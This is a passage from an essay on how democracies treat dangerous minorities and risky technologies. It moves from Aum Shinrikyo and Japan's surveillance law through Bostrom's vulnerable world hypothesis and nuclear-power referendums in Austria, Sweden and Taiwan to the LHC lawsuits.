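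These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Before the election, Aum killed particular people who might expose it, so the defeat cannot explain those killings. But it may have contributed to Aum's later attempts to kill strangers in large numbers. It is hard to say how much, because Aum was also fighting lawsuits and hostile neighbours in 1990, and much of the testimony about Asahara's motives comes from followers on trial, who had reason to blame him for the decisions.

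Even if the defeat did push Aum towards mass murder, the voters did nothing wrong. Nobody owes a candidate a seat in parliament to keep him peaceful, and a country that gave out seats for that reason would invite more threats. The case does count against the common hope that taking part in elections will lead an extreme group to accept losing.

### What the police knew

Police found an Aum badge in the Sakamotos' home but made no arrests. In February 1990 one of the killers, who had fled the group, anonymously sent police a map showing where the baby's body was. They searched but did not find it. The Irish Times quotes an early investigator of the group who called the police "very half-hearted". After the Matsumoto attack, detectives focused on a local man who had called for help. His wife was the victim who died in 2008.

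By late 1994 a police laboratory had found sarin residue in soil near Aum's compound below Mount Fuji, and on 1 January 1995 a national newspaper reported the discovery. Police planned a large raid for 22 March. Aum learned that a raid was coming and attacked the subway two days before it, apparently to disrupt the investigation.

Officials hesitated partly because they were wary of seeming to repeat the persecution of new religions. Before 1945 the Japanese state had jailed the leaders of such groups and demolished the buildings of one of them, Omoto. The postwar constitution guaranteed religious freedom. Aum exploited officials' wariness in 1989, when its members protested and went to court after Tokyo's government delayed recognising the group. Officials also faced legal obstacles, since no Japanese law specifically prohibited making sarin and each prefecture's police had limited power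 to act outside its own territory.

But religious tolerance is a poor excuse for the failure in the Sakamoto case. Under the belief–action distinction, murder is conduct, so detectives could have investigated the family's disappearance without judging Aum's doctrines. Better detective work in 1989 might have prevented both gas attacks without restricting anyone's freedom of religion.

### From a ban on sarin to surveillance of a group

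Parliament first closed the gap in the criminal law by passing two laws within five weeks of the subway attack. One was a general ban on chemical weapons, which Japan also needed in order to join the international Chemical Weapons Convention. The other targeted sarin and similar poisons. Making or possessing sarin was now a crime in itself, so police no longer had to wait until someone was harmed. Both laws apply to everyone and require no judgement about anybody's religion.

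The next measure applied only to Aum. In October 1995 the Tokyo District Court ordered the dissolution of its religious corporation. Jiji Press' *オウム解散命令の記録廃棄 「永久保存」対象外、06年に* (2022) explains that the Religious Corporations Act allows this for unlawful acts that clearly and seriously harm the public welfare. The Supreme Court rejected Aum's final appeal in January 1996, reasoning that dissolution took away the corporation's legal status and property but did not forbid anyone to believe or worship. The justices regarded any loss of places of worship as an indirect effect.

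The Public Security Intelligence Agency, which monitors groups it considers dangerous, wanted to go further. In 1996 it asked for a complete ban on Aum under the Subversive Activities Prevention Act, a 1952 law that parliament wrote with communist violence in mind. The decision belonged to the independent Public Security Examination Commission, which refused in January 1997, less than two years after the attack. The commission accepted that Aum had committed violent subversion, but the Act also required sufficient reason to think that the group clearly would do so again. The commission gave this prediction the kind of scrutiny that Carrie Buck's case never got, and found it too weak because Aum's leaders were in custody and its corporation was bankrupt.

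Many Japanese thought the refusal reckless. Followers regrouped, ran profitable computer shops and moved into towns where residents protested against them. Some local governments refused to register them as residents. Japan compiles its electoral roll from the resident register, so a believer who was denied registration could also lose her vote. The Supreme Court ruled against the practice in 2003.

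In December 1999 parliament passed a law with a lower threshold, covering organisations whose members have committed indiscriminate mass murder as part of the group's activities. The commission may place such an organisation under observation for up to three years at a time, and may renew the order. It needs one of several grounds, along with a continuing need to know what the group is doing. 日本時事新聞's *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求 9回目 報告事項に金品受け取りの仕組みを追加* (2026) lists the four that the agency now relies on:

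- The person behind the murders still influences the group.
- Someone who was an officer at the time is still an officer.
- The group keeps a doctrine that recommends murder.
- Other facts show a danger that it will commit mass murder.

A group under observation must report its members, property and assets every three months and let officials inspect its buildings, but its members may still meet, worship and recruit. Parliament had therefore changed the question from whether Aum would clearly attack again, which the commission answered in 1997, to whether the state had good reason to keep watching it, which was easier to answer.

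### The successor groups in 2025 and 2026

Three groups continue Aum's teaching or descend from it. Aleph, the largest, and a smaller group that split from it both openly revere Asahara. The third, Hikari no Wa, says it has rejected him. Together they had about 1,600 members in January 2025, after membership had long held steady at 1,650, according to the intelligence agency's annual review, 公安調査庁's *内外情勢の回顧と展望*. Jiji Press' *Aum Shinrikyo Successors Continue to Gain New Young Members* reported that more than 860 people joined in the decade through 2023.

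Since 2023 the commission has also restricted what Aleph may do with its property. On 4 September 2026 it barred the group for six months from using all or part of 15 sites and from accepting gifts, the eighth such order. The commission relied on a provision for groups whose danger officials cannot measure, according to its summary of the decision (公安審査委員会, *決定の概要*, 2026). It did not find that Aleph was preparing an attack. Aleph had failed to report some members, three sites, eight businesses and at least ten bank accounts, and it sent nobody to the hearing. The agency thinks Aleph is hiding assets to avoid paying compensation it owes Aum's victims.

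An order of this kind is easier to justify than punishment for belief, because Aleph could end it by filing complete reports. But it does more than encourage disclosure. The agency itself attributes the fall in membership partly to the closure of training halls, which made recruitment harder and led people to leave. In 1996 the Supreme Court said that dissolution did not stop anyone from worshipping with others, but that reasoning is harder to apply to an order that closes the places where they worship and forbids offerings.

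The commission found that Asahara's second son is an officer of Aleph, and the agency says he has secretly directed the group as its guru. But he denies ever having been a member and is suing the government over an attempted inspection of his home, according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Aum Leader's 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026).

On 2 November 2026 the agency asked the commission to renew the observation order, which expires on 31 January 2027, for a ninth time. According to 日本時事新聞, the agency argues that Asahara still has absolute influence over all three groups, eight years after his execution. It cites as evidence both the reverence two of the groups show him and Hikari no Wa's rejection of him, which it calls a pretence to escape observation. The agency may be right, because groups do lie about themselves, and it points to Buddhist images that it says stand in for Asahara. But if devotion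 and renunciation both count as signs of danger, a group has no obvious way to show that it has changed. In 2017 the Tokyo District Court found the case against Hikari no Wa inadequate and cancelled its observation order, but a higher court reversed that decision in 2019.

Courts have sometimes protected the successor groups against the police. In 2010 Tokyo police announced that Aum had been behind the 1995 shooting of the national police chief, although prosecutors had never charged anyone. Aleph sued, and in 2013 two courts awarded it damages of one million yen, so even the most hated religious group in the country kept the presumption of innocence.

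### What intolerant and unreasonable people are owed

Karl Popper gave the best-known argument against unlimited tolerance in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that if a society tolerates even people who are bent on destroying tolerance, they will succeed. But he thought governments would be unwise to silence intolerant doctrines while argument and public opinion could keep them in check, and he reserved force for movements that refuse to argue and teach their followers to answer arguments with violence.

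Three months before the February 1990 election, Aum killed a lawyer for criticizing it. Police could not prove this, and at the time of the election public opinion still seemed to be keeping Aum in check, because voters were laughing at it. By Popper's standard, force was already justified. His argument covers when a government may use force, but not how it can find out whether that time has come.

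In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that an intolerant sect cannot complain when others do not tolerate it, because a person can only complain about violations of principles he accepts himself. But he held that others may restrict the sect's freedom only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security, or that of free institutions, is in danger. Rawls expected such danger to be uncommon, because he thought a weak sect living under just institutions would tend to become more tolerant unless it grew very fast.

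Aum counts against this expectation. It had perhaps 10,000 followers in Japan and no seat in parliament, yet ten followers were able to poison thousands of people. A sect's size used to be a fair guide to the harm it could do, but it no longer is when the sect has a weapon like sarin. Aum is less of a problem for Rawls's rule itself, which depends on a reasonable belief in danger, because nerve gas residue outside a compound is a good reason to believe there is danger.

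Rawls later called people unreasonable if they refuse to offer others fair terms of cooperation or to keep to them. A person can hold very strange beliefs without being unreasonable in this technical sense. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he wrote that if doctrines reject democratic freedoms, a free society must contain them "like war and disease", but he said little about what a society may do to contain them.

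Jonathan Quong took up that question in *The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens* (2004). He argues that unreasonable citizens keep the ordinary rights and benefits of citizenship but have no right to do things whose purpose is to deny other people's equal rights, because rights exist to protect people within a fair system of cooperation. He also accepts policies meant to stop unreasonable ideas from spreading. If unreasonable citizens keep their ordinary rights, the towns that refused to register Aum's followers were plainly wrong, since a believer needs an address, a school and a vote like anyone else. Policies against the spread of unreasonable ideas would let a state obstruct Aleph's recruitment even if no attack is near, which goes well beyond what American courts permit under *Brandenburg*. The weakness of such policies is that officials have to decide whose ideas are unreasonable, and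 the dispute over Hikari no Wa shows how hard it can be to prove the officials wrong.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that a law needs a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view, and that some points of view do not qualify. Without that restriction, anyone with a vicious or deranged objection could veto any law. Aum's leaders taught that killing a person could save him from a worse fate in his next life. Under Estlund's theory, the ban on sarin would not need a justification acceptable to someone who opposed it for that reason.

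The same person can have another objection that does count. A woman who joined Aleph in 2015, for example, might complain that officials search the building where she lives because of murders committed when she was a child. Anyone in her position could make that complaint, whatever they thought of Asahara, so the state owes her a justification she could accept, which would have to rest on evidence about Aleph today. Sorting objections in this way also protects people who warn of disasters that others find absurd. Aum issued such a warning in 1990, but it was disqualified because it was willing to kill, not because of the warning.

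Estlund argues that an objection qualifies or fails on its merits, whatever the majority thinks of it, so a majority cannot disqualify its opponents' objections just by saying so. In practice, though, officials and courts still have to judge the merits.

### People who need no votes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom is concerned with people whom no vote could restrain. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way for anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with common household materials. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, and many cities would have been destroyed. A real nuclear bomb needs material that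 is very hard to produce, which Bostrom regards as luck.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at preventing crimes and governing itself globally. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He calls the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

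Bostrom argues that states cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Among billions of people, there are also a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, who would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves. They intend the harm, unlike well-meaning actors who misjudge a risk.

Suppose that one person in a million belongs to this residual. That would be 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion, and about 100 voters in a country with 100 million. They would lose every vote, but they could act without winning one. How dangerous they are depends on what they can get hold of. If each of the 8,000 independently has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999999^8,000, or about 0.8%. If a new technology raises each person's chance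 to one in 10,000, the yearly figure rises to 1 − 0.9999^8,000, or about 55%, even though the group is no larger.

Aum supports part of this argument, because its leaders were willing to kill strangers on a large scale and found people to help. But they had trained scientists, years to prepare and a great deal of money, and their subway attack killed 14 people. In 1995, a group willing to commit mass murder was still very far from being able to devastate a civilisation. It is also unclear whether Aum belonged to the residual, since its leaders expected to survive Armageddon and attacked the subway to protect themselves from a police raid.

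Bostrom concludes that if a technology let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials, general protection against it would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. In some cases, the surveillance would have to be in place before the technology was invented. He gives the extreme example of everyone having to wear a device with cameras and microphones, while monitors watch the output. He also discusses narrower measures, such as background checks in some biological laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely watched companies.

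Universal surveillance would endanger the freedom it is supposed to protect. A government that could monitor every conversation could find its critics as easily as terrorists, and voters might never be able to remove it. Bostrom does not claim that his argument settles whether such a system would be desirable. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

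A surveillance system that classified 99.9% of people correctly would identify nearly all of the 8,000, but it would also flag about 8 million innocent people, so only about one suspect in a thousand would be guilty. Japan's law mostly avoids this problem because it applies to about 1,600 people in groups with a known connection to mass murder.

*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, adds that oppression can create the people whom surveillance is meant to stop. The effect is named after a scientist in a novel by Liu Cixin. Her persecution during China's Cultural Revolution leads her to invite aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and whether surveillance does more harm than good depends on the size of the effect. If surveillance stopped 90% of attempts, the number of people making them would have to grow tenfold to cancel the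 benefit. If it stopped only 20%, growth of 25% would be enough.

Japan's surveillance law is also limited because it applies only to a group that has already committed mass murder. That would be too late for a weapon that could kill a seventh of humanity the first time anyone used it. The 1995 ban on sarin restricted a substance, so it covered groups that had not attacked anyone and did not require watching the whole population. Such controls can work while a weapon needs rare materials or specialised equipment, but they would fail in the case that worries Bostrom most, where the ingredients are in every house.

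## Popular votes on nuclear power in Austria, Sweden and Taiwan

Aum's candidates lost decisively. Votes on nuclear power have often been closer, with ordinary citizens on both sides, so they are better cases for asking how large a majority a dangerous technology should need. Nuclear power raises some of the same difficulties as catastrophic technology on a smaller scale, because its waste stays dangerous far longer than any government lasts and fallout crosses borders. A reactor accident would not end humanity. UN agencies estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl, the worst accident so far, might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most heavily exposed to its radiation.

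### Austria's finished plant

By the autumn of 1978 Austria had finished building a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream of Vienna. It had cost about eight billion schillings, and the fuel was ready for loading. After years of protest the Socialist chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, agreed to a referendum, and his government expected a clear Yes vote, according to the conservation group Naturschutzbund. On 5 November voters rejected the law that would have let the plant start. Interior ministry figures in *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum* show 1,606,777 votes against and 1,576,709 in favour (50.47% to 49.53%), on a turnout of 64%. The margin was 30,068 votes, so if 15,035 No voters had switched sides, the law would have passed.

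The vote blocked one law but did not clearly make the plant illegal, and Kreisky feared that its owners would go to court for an operating permit. His government therefore drafted a very short law banning nuclear power, and parliament passed it unanimously on 15 December. Most of the Socialists who voted for the ban had wanted the plant to open.

So the losers accepted the result, but the count is no evidence that the winners were right. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of three million independent voters is almost certain to be correct if each voter has even a slight advantage over chance. But if each voter had independently had a 55% chance of being right, the correct side would have received about 1.75 million votes, give or take a few thousand, and neither side got more than 1.61 million. The count is equally consistent with voters who were right 50.5% of the time, in which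 case the majority was almost certainly right, and with voters who were right 49.5% of the time, in which case it was almost certainly wrong.

Some Austrians also doubted that the vote was about the plant. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote No. A study published in 1979 found that some conservatives who favoured nuclear power had done so, while many Socialists who opposed it had stayed at home, but concluded that the result would have been much the same without the party politics. The chairman of the society that published the study was a Socialist who supported nuclear power, so he had little reason to defend the outcome. PLAGE, an anti-nuclear group, cites a poll of 1,500 Austrians in mid-1980 in which 52.5% were still against opening Zwentendorf.

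The owners kept the plant in working order in case voters changed their minds. In November 1980 about 421,000 people signed a petition to repeal the ban, and about 147,000 signed a rival petition to put it in the constitution. Neither changed the law. In 1985, a year before Chernobyl, the owners decided to liquidate, after total costs of about 14 billion schillings. Parliament wrote the ban into constitutional law in 1999, so undoing a decision made by 50.47% of voters would now take two thirds of parliament. The ban is still in force in 2026.

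### Sweden's three options

The Swedish vote followed a partial meltdown in 1979 at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Sweden then had six reactors in operation and six more that were finished or under construction. Parliament fixed the options by a special law in January 1980, two months before the vote, according to Statistics Sweden (1980). Swedes call the options "lines":

- Line 1, which the conservatives supported, was to run up to twelve reactors and phase them out at a pace that protected jobs and welfare.
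- Line 2, which the Social Democrats and Liberals supported, repeated the text of Line 1 and added energy saving and public ownership of large power plants.
- Line 3, which the Centre Party and the Communists supported, was to start no more reactors and close the existing six within ten years.

On 23 March, Line 2 received 39.1% of the votes, Line 3 38.7% and Line 1 18.9%, and 3.3% of the ballots were blank. Line 2 led Line 3 by 22,433 votes, and no option had a majority.

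Supporters of nuclear power could read the combined 58% for Lines 1 and 2 as a mandate for all twelve reactors, while opponents could point out that all three options promised an eventual phase-out, so almost everyone who took part had formally voted to end nuclear power. The ballot offered no option for Swedes who wanted to keep it permanently.

Splitting the supporters of twelve reactors between two lines also nearly changed which option came first. If 11,217 people had switched from Line 2 to Line 3, the ten-year closure would have come first even though about 58% still preferred one of the slower options. Line 2 would probably have beaten either of the others in a two-way vote, since most Line 1 voters presumably preferred it to early closure, and most Line 3 voters presumably preferred it to Line 1, which left out public ownership. Parliament therefore had a fair reason to follow Line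 2. Voters whose preferred option was missing have a stronger complaint, and equal votes don't help them because the unfairness comes from whoever writes the ballot.

The Swedish vote was only advisory. Parliament decided that the last reactor should close by 2010, and meanwhile all twelve reactors came into operation. Only two closed because of the policy. In 2010, parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. Holmberg (2023), in *Ännu ett kärnkraftsval*, found that support for using nuclear power in the long term rose by 14 percentage points in 2022, to 54%, the largest one-year change since the issue became political in the 1970s. Sweden still runs six reactors, and in 2025 parliament approved state loans for more.

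Sweden has never held a second referendum. Voters were never asked whether they wanted to keep nuclear power permanently, and nobody under 64 in 2026 was old enough to vote in 1980. Someone who voted for Line 3 might object that a two-vote majority in parliament should not be able to reverse a decision of the people, but these facts weaken that objection.

### Taiwan's quarter rule

Taiwan's last working reactor, at the Maanshan plant, shut down in May 2025 when its 40-year licence expired. The governing Democratic Progressive Party had opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1986, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). Opposition parties, which controlled the legislature, called a referendum for 23 August on whether Maanshan should continue operating once the regulator confirmed there were no safety concerns. The vote was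 4,341,432 in favour and 1,511,693 against, or 74% to 26%, according to IFES (2025), which tracks elections.

The measure failed anyway. Under the Central Election Commission's *Referendum Act* (2018), Yes votes must outnumber No votes and equal at least a quarter of all eligible voters. Lee's *Referendum on extending No. 3 nuclear power plant operation defeated* (2025) puts that threshold at 5,000,523 votes, and only 21.7% of eligible voters voted Yes.

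International IDEA's *Quorum requirements for a referendum to be valid* classes Taiwan's rule as an approval quorum, a minimum number of Yes votes, though people often call it a turnout rule. With a minimum turnout, opponents could defeat themselves by voting, because their ballots would help make the referendum valid. Under Taiwan's rule, a No vote never helps the Yes side, but it may be pointless, since opponents who expect the Yes vote to fall short of a quarter of eligible voters can stay at home and win.

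Taiwan's requirement that Yes votes equal at least a quarter of the electorate works as a supermajority rule that becomes stricter as fewer people vote. In August 2025, with turnout just under 30%, the Yes side would have needed 85% of the valid votes. If more than half of the electorate casts valid votes, any majority of those votes is already more than a quarter of the electorate, so the requirement has no effect.

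Low turnout also makes the 74% hard to interpret. In *Analyzing the Narratives Behind Taiwan’s Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum*, Li, Ho and Chen attribute the turnout to voter fatigue, since many Taiwanese had voted on recalling legislators less than a month before. The National Nuclear Abolition Action Platform (2025), which campaigned for No, saw it as public disapproval of party squabbles. Supporters of the plant could not claim that the people had approved it. Only 7.5% of the electorate had voted No, so opponents could hardly claim a public rejection either.

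Both the quorum and the date of the vote resulted from party politics. When legislators adopted the 25% quorum in 2017, they rejected an opposition motion for 20%, according to the Taipei Times (2017). The Yes vote in 2025 would have cleared 20%. In 2019 legislators moved referendums away from elections, to a Saturday in August every second year. The opposition majority reversed the 2019 change in December 2025. Under the Central Election Commission's *Referendum Act* (2025), a referendum must now be held on the same day as a nationwide election if one falls within the permitted period.

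Taiwan voted again on 28 November 2026, the day of local elections, on whether to use nuclear power to revitalise the economy and abolish the "nuclear-free homeland" policy. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports a provisional count of 7,434,677 in favour and 4,557,768 against. Support fell from 74% of valid votes in 2025 to 62%, but the measure passed easily because Yes votes now came to 37% of the electorate. Yes votes rose by 71% and No votes tripled. The comparison is rough because the two questions were different, but it suggests that many opponents stayed at home in 2025 and that the 74% exaggerated support for nuclear power.

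Although the 2025 referendum failed, the state power company applied in March 2026 to restart Maanshan, under a law that the legislature had amended shortly before the plant closed. The regulator finished reviewing the plan in September, but the company must still complete safety inspections and an earthquake assessment, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). The economics minister has said the plant could run again as soon as 2028.

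The 2026 victory also does not restart any reactors by itself. The cabinet said it would respect the result but set three conditions for nuclear power: assured safety, a solution for the waste, and social consensus. The Referendum Act obliges the government to carry out a policy that voters approve and forbids officials to change course for two years. But ministers can delay for a long time by demanding consensus even after a 62% vote. The government has already let reactor licences run out despite a 2018 referendum in which voters struck out the legal deadline for closing all reactors, by 5,895,560 to 4,014,215 according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwanese vote to keep nuclear in energy mix*.

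Ministers have one good reason not to read too much into the latest result. The political scientist Wei-hao Huang said in ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026) that he had barely seen the subject come up during the campaign. He thought the opposition had used the question to bring its supporters out for the local elections.

### When one option cannot be undone

Taiwan's quorum applies only to Yes votes, so it violates neutrality, one of the conditions from which May derived majority rule. People who defend rules that favor No usually argue that a refusal, unlike an accident, can be reversed.

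The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher put a version of this argument into mathematical form in 1974. Suppose a plant is equally likely to be safe, with a benefit of 10, or unsafe, with a permanent loss of 8. Starting it now has an expected value of (10 − 8)/2 = 1, which is better than never starting it. But if a year of testing would reveal whether it is safe, voters could wait and start it only if it passed. Waiting is then worth 10/2 = 5, minus any loss from the delay, so they should wait if that loss is less than 4.

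This supports waiting only where people will learn something in the meantime and can tolerate the delay. It does not support a permanent ban, which would prevent people from benefiting from whatever they learned.

People also disagree about which option is permanent. Starting Zwentendorf would have left Austria with a radioactive building and waste to guard. But the decision not to start it also became harder to reverse as the owners sold the fuel rods and the staff took jobs elsewhere. And if a country burns coal while it waits, deaths from the smoke are as irreversible as deaths from a meltdown.

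A quorum like Taiwan's protects whatever the ballot treats as the status quo, whether or not that outcome is permanent. If the question in August 2025 had been whether Maanshan should stay closed, and the same people had turned out with the same views, that proposal would also have failed, with only 7.5% of the electorate in favour.

### How large a majority to require

If some tilt is justified, someone has to decide how much. A toy version of Buchanan and Tullock's model, from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), puts numbers on the choice. Let x be the share of votes that a measure needs, h the harm to those overruled, and c the cost of reaching agreement. The total cost is

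h(1 − x) + cx²

The first term shrinks as x rises, because fewer people can be on the losing side when a measure passes. The second term grows faster and faster, because the last few people are the hardest to win over. Raising the threshold a little saves h and costs 2cx, so the total is lowest where the two are equal, at x = h/2c. If h = c, the best threshold is one half. If h = 1.8c, it is 90%. Once h reaches 2c, the best rule is unanimity. With c set to 1, the total costs are:

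| Harm to those overruled | Total cost at 50% | Total cost at 90% | Total cost at 100% | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 50% |
| h = 1.8 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 90% |
| h = 10 | 5.25 | 1.81 | 1.00 | 100% |

A 90% threshold for switching on the machine that might kill all 100 people matches many people's intuitions. It stops 51 people from gambling with the lives of the other 49, but lets 95 overrule 5. However, the model yields this threshold only for a limited range of harms. If being overruled may mean death, h is probably far above 2c, in which case a single person can keep the machine off, however odd her reasons.

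The toy model also needs a value for h, which is often what people disagree about. Supporters of Zwentendorf thought the plant was safe, so they would have set h low and accepted a bare majority, while opponents would have set it high and demanded near-unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock avoid this problem by imagining that people choose the voting rule before they know which questions will come up. But Austrians in 1978 already knew the question, and each side could have worked out which threshold would let it win.

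Committee members can bargain with someone who holds out, by changing the plan or paying her, but 20 million voters in a referendum cannot. A high threshold therefore blocks more proposals in a national vote than in a committee, including some that would have done good.

### The default option

The main objection to the model concerns failed proposals. Douglas Rae, who had shown why people might choose majority rule in advance, argued in the 1970s that requiring near-unanimity favours whatever happens when nobody can agree. The model counts the harm people suffer when others act without their consent, but not the harm they suffer when others block an action they need.

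In an example from the philosopher Brian Barry, five strangers share a railway compartment with no sign saying whether smoking is allowed. Some want to smoke, and the others hate smoke. A rule that allows smoking only if all five agree gives the non-smokers what they want, and a rule that bans it only if all five agree gives the smokers what they want. Both rules require unanimity, and the passengers would have to settle which one applied before they could use either.

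The toy model can include this with one more term. Let d be the harm people suffer when a useful measure fails, and suppose it grows with the threshold x, so the total cost is h(1 − x) + dx + cx². The best threshold is then x = (h − d)/2c. With h = 1.8c, it is still 90% if d = 0, but falls to 50% if d = 0.8c. A high threshold is therefore justified when acting is much more dangerous than failing to act, and the case for it disappears as the two dangers approach each other.

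Rejecting nuclear power also carries risks, because other fuels kill people too. Widely used estimates put deaths from accidents and air pollution at about 25 per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, about 3 from gas and about 0.03 from nuclear power, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's reactor closures were causing about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly from pollution from the coal plants that replaced them.

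For Taiwan, the Anthropocene Institute's *Save Maanshan* estimates 742 premature deaths if coal replaced 30.28 terawatt-hours of the plant's output. The institute campaigns for nuclear power, and its assumption that coal would fill the gap makes the closure look worse, because Taiwan now gets nearly half its electricity from gas. If gas filled the whole gap, the same method would give about 85 deaths. Both figures are estimates from averages, and nobody could identify the individual victims.

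If any decision that may kill people who object to it should require a high threshold, then so should a ban on nuclear power. Austria's ban began with 50.47% of the vote. Someone whose lungs suffer from the coal that Austria burned instead could say that a bare majority had imposed a risk on her, the same objection that the plant's opponents made to the plant.

But requiring a large majority for both options does not protect both groups. Suppose Austria and Sweden had each required 60% to allow reactors and 60% to forbid them. Neither side would have reached 60% in either country, since even in Sweden the larger side had at most 58%. Zwentendorf, which had not yet been permitted to start, would have stayed off, while the six reactors already operating in Sweden would have kept running. Two countries with similar divisions of opinion would have ended up with opposite policies only because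 Sweden had started reactors before its vote and Austria had not.

People can choose a default by asking which mistake would be worse and whether they could correct it. This seems reasonable when nearly everyone agrees on the answer. When they don't, they need a separate procedure for choosing the default. A supermajority rule cannot be that procedure, because it would need a default too.

### People who bear the risk without a vote

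A voting threshold is a share of the electorate, which in all three countries excluded people the reactors could have harmed. Sweden's Barsebäck plant stood about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen, across a strait. Danes had no vote in the 1980 referendum, and their governments spent years pressing Sweden to close the plant. Its two reactors, the only ones closed because of the phase-out policy, shut down in 1999 and 2005.

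In Austria, the westernmost state, Vorarlberg, voted about 84% against the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, which was more than 400 kilometres away. Without Vorarlberg's votes, the plant would have opened. Vorarlberg's residents had no vote on a Swiss plant planned near the border, but opposition to it had helped build the state's anti-nuclear movement, as Naturschutzbund notes.

The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that an electorate should include everyone whose interests a decision affects. He started from the problem that a group cannot vote on who belongs to it, because it would first have to know who may vote. The usual solution is to use borders, which he thought made some sense as a rough guide to whose interests are linked. But where borders don't match those links, this reason for using them no longer applies.

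Goodin then showed that the principle gives more people a vote than it first appears to. The vote can't be limited to the people the decision actually affects, because who they are depends on how the vote goes. If Austrians reject the plant, no Slovak downstream is exposed to it, so the Slovaks turn out not to have needed a vote, even though their votes might have changed the result. To avoid this circularity, Goodin counted everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, which comes close to giving everyone in the world a vote on everything.

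He accepted this as an ideal but recognised that nobody is about to put it into practice. As a second best, he suggested limiting what a state may do to outsiders, or making it compensate them. Critics reply that a tiny chance of harm is a poor reason to give someone an equal vote, because billions of people who are barely affected could then outvote the few who live beside the plant.

Governments have moved slightly in Goodin's direction. Sweden let resident foreigners vote in its 1980 referendum, and the Swedish Social Science Data Service lists them separately in its data. A Swiss initiative of 1979 would have gone further by requiring the consent of voters around each proposed plant and of every canton within 30 kilometres of it. The voters of one canton could then have stopped a plant that the rest of the country wanted. Voters rejected the initiative by 965,927 to 920,480, according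 to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums, so a national majority denied a veto to the people closest to the danger.

Taiwan stores low-level nuclear waste on Orchid Island, and in August 2025 voters there supported the Maanshan nuclear plant by 344 to 181. Lee treats this as a sign that even the people most likely to be affected lean towards nuclear power. But the result is very weak evidence that the islanders consent, because turnout was 12.1% and the 344 were only about 8% of the island's eligible voters.

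A referendum can also keep an electorate from expanding. In 2022 Taiwan held one on lowering the voting age in elections to 18. The legislature had backed the change by 109 votes to none, and 5,647,102 people voted for it against 5,016,427, according to the Taipei Times (2022). It failed because a constitutional amendment needs Yes votes from half of all eligible voters, which was 9,619,697. People who already had the vote decided whether to extend it to others, under a rule that favoured the status quo.

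A country whose people cannot vote on a neighbour's reactors can sometimes challenge them in court, as Austria has done repeatedly. In September 2025 the European Union's highest court sided with Austria and annulled the approval of Hungarian state aid for two new reactors at the Paks plant. The deciding issue was whether Hungary had followed the rules for awarding the construction contract, and Austrians' fear of an accident played no part in the ruling.

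Later generations cannot vote or sue, and spent fuel will remain dangerous to them for roughly 100,000 years. Under Goodin's principle, present voters should count their interests, but the principle doesn't settle whether those interests favor nuclear power. People in the year 2200 would presumably prefer less nuclear waste, but also less warming from coal and gas. Someone who claims to speak for them has to weigh one against the other, and is likely to conclude that they would favor the policy she already supports.

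Compensation is easier to arrange. Swedish reactor owners pay into a waste-disposal fund through a fee on the electricity they produce, so later taxpayers should not have to bear the whole cost. Such a fund can pay for tunnels and guards, but it could not compensate anyone for a catastrophe that killed everyone.

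## A few people who feared the end of the world: the lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

In 2008 a few people went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) because they feared it could destroy the Earth. The LHC smashes beams of subatomic particles together in a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border. Physicists built it to look for particles that theory predicted but nobody had observed, and in 2012 they found the most famous of them, the Higgs boson. Under some theories, the collider could also make microscopic black holes. Nearly all physicists expected any such black hole to vanish at once, but the objectors thought one might survive, sink into the Earth and consume it.

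CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, then had 20 member states. Each state had one vote on CERN's council, which decides most matters by simple majority. A majority of governments could therefore approve the collider, and individuals had no vote.

### The case in Hawaii

The best-known lawsuit came from Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*. They sued CERN and several U.S. agencies in Hawaii in March 2008. Besides black holes, they feared "strangelets", clumps of hypothetical matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. They also feared magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that might set off another runaway reaction.

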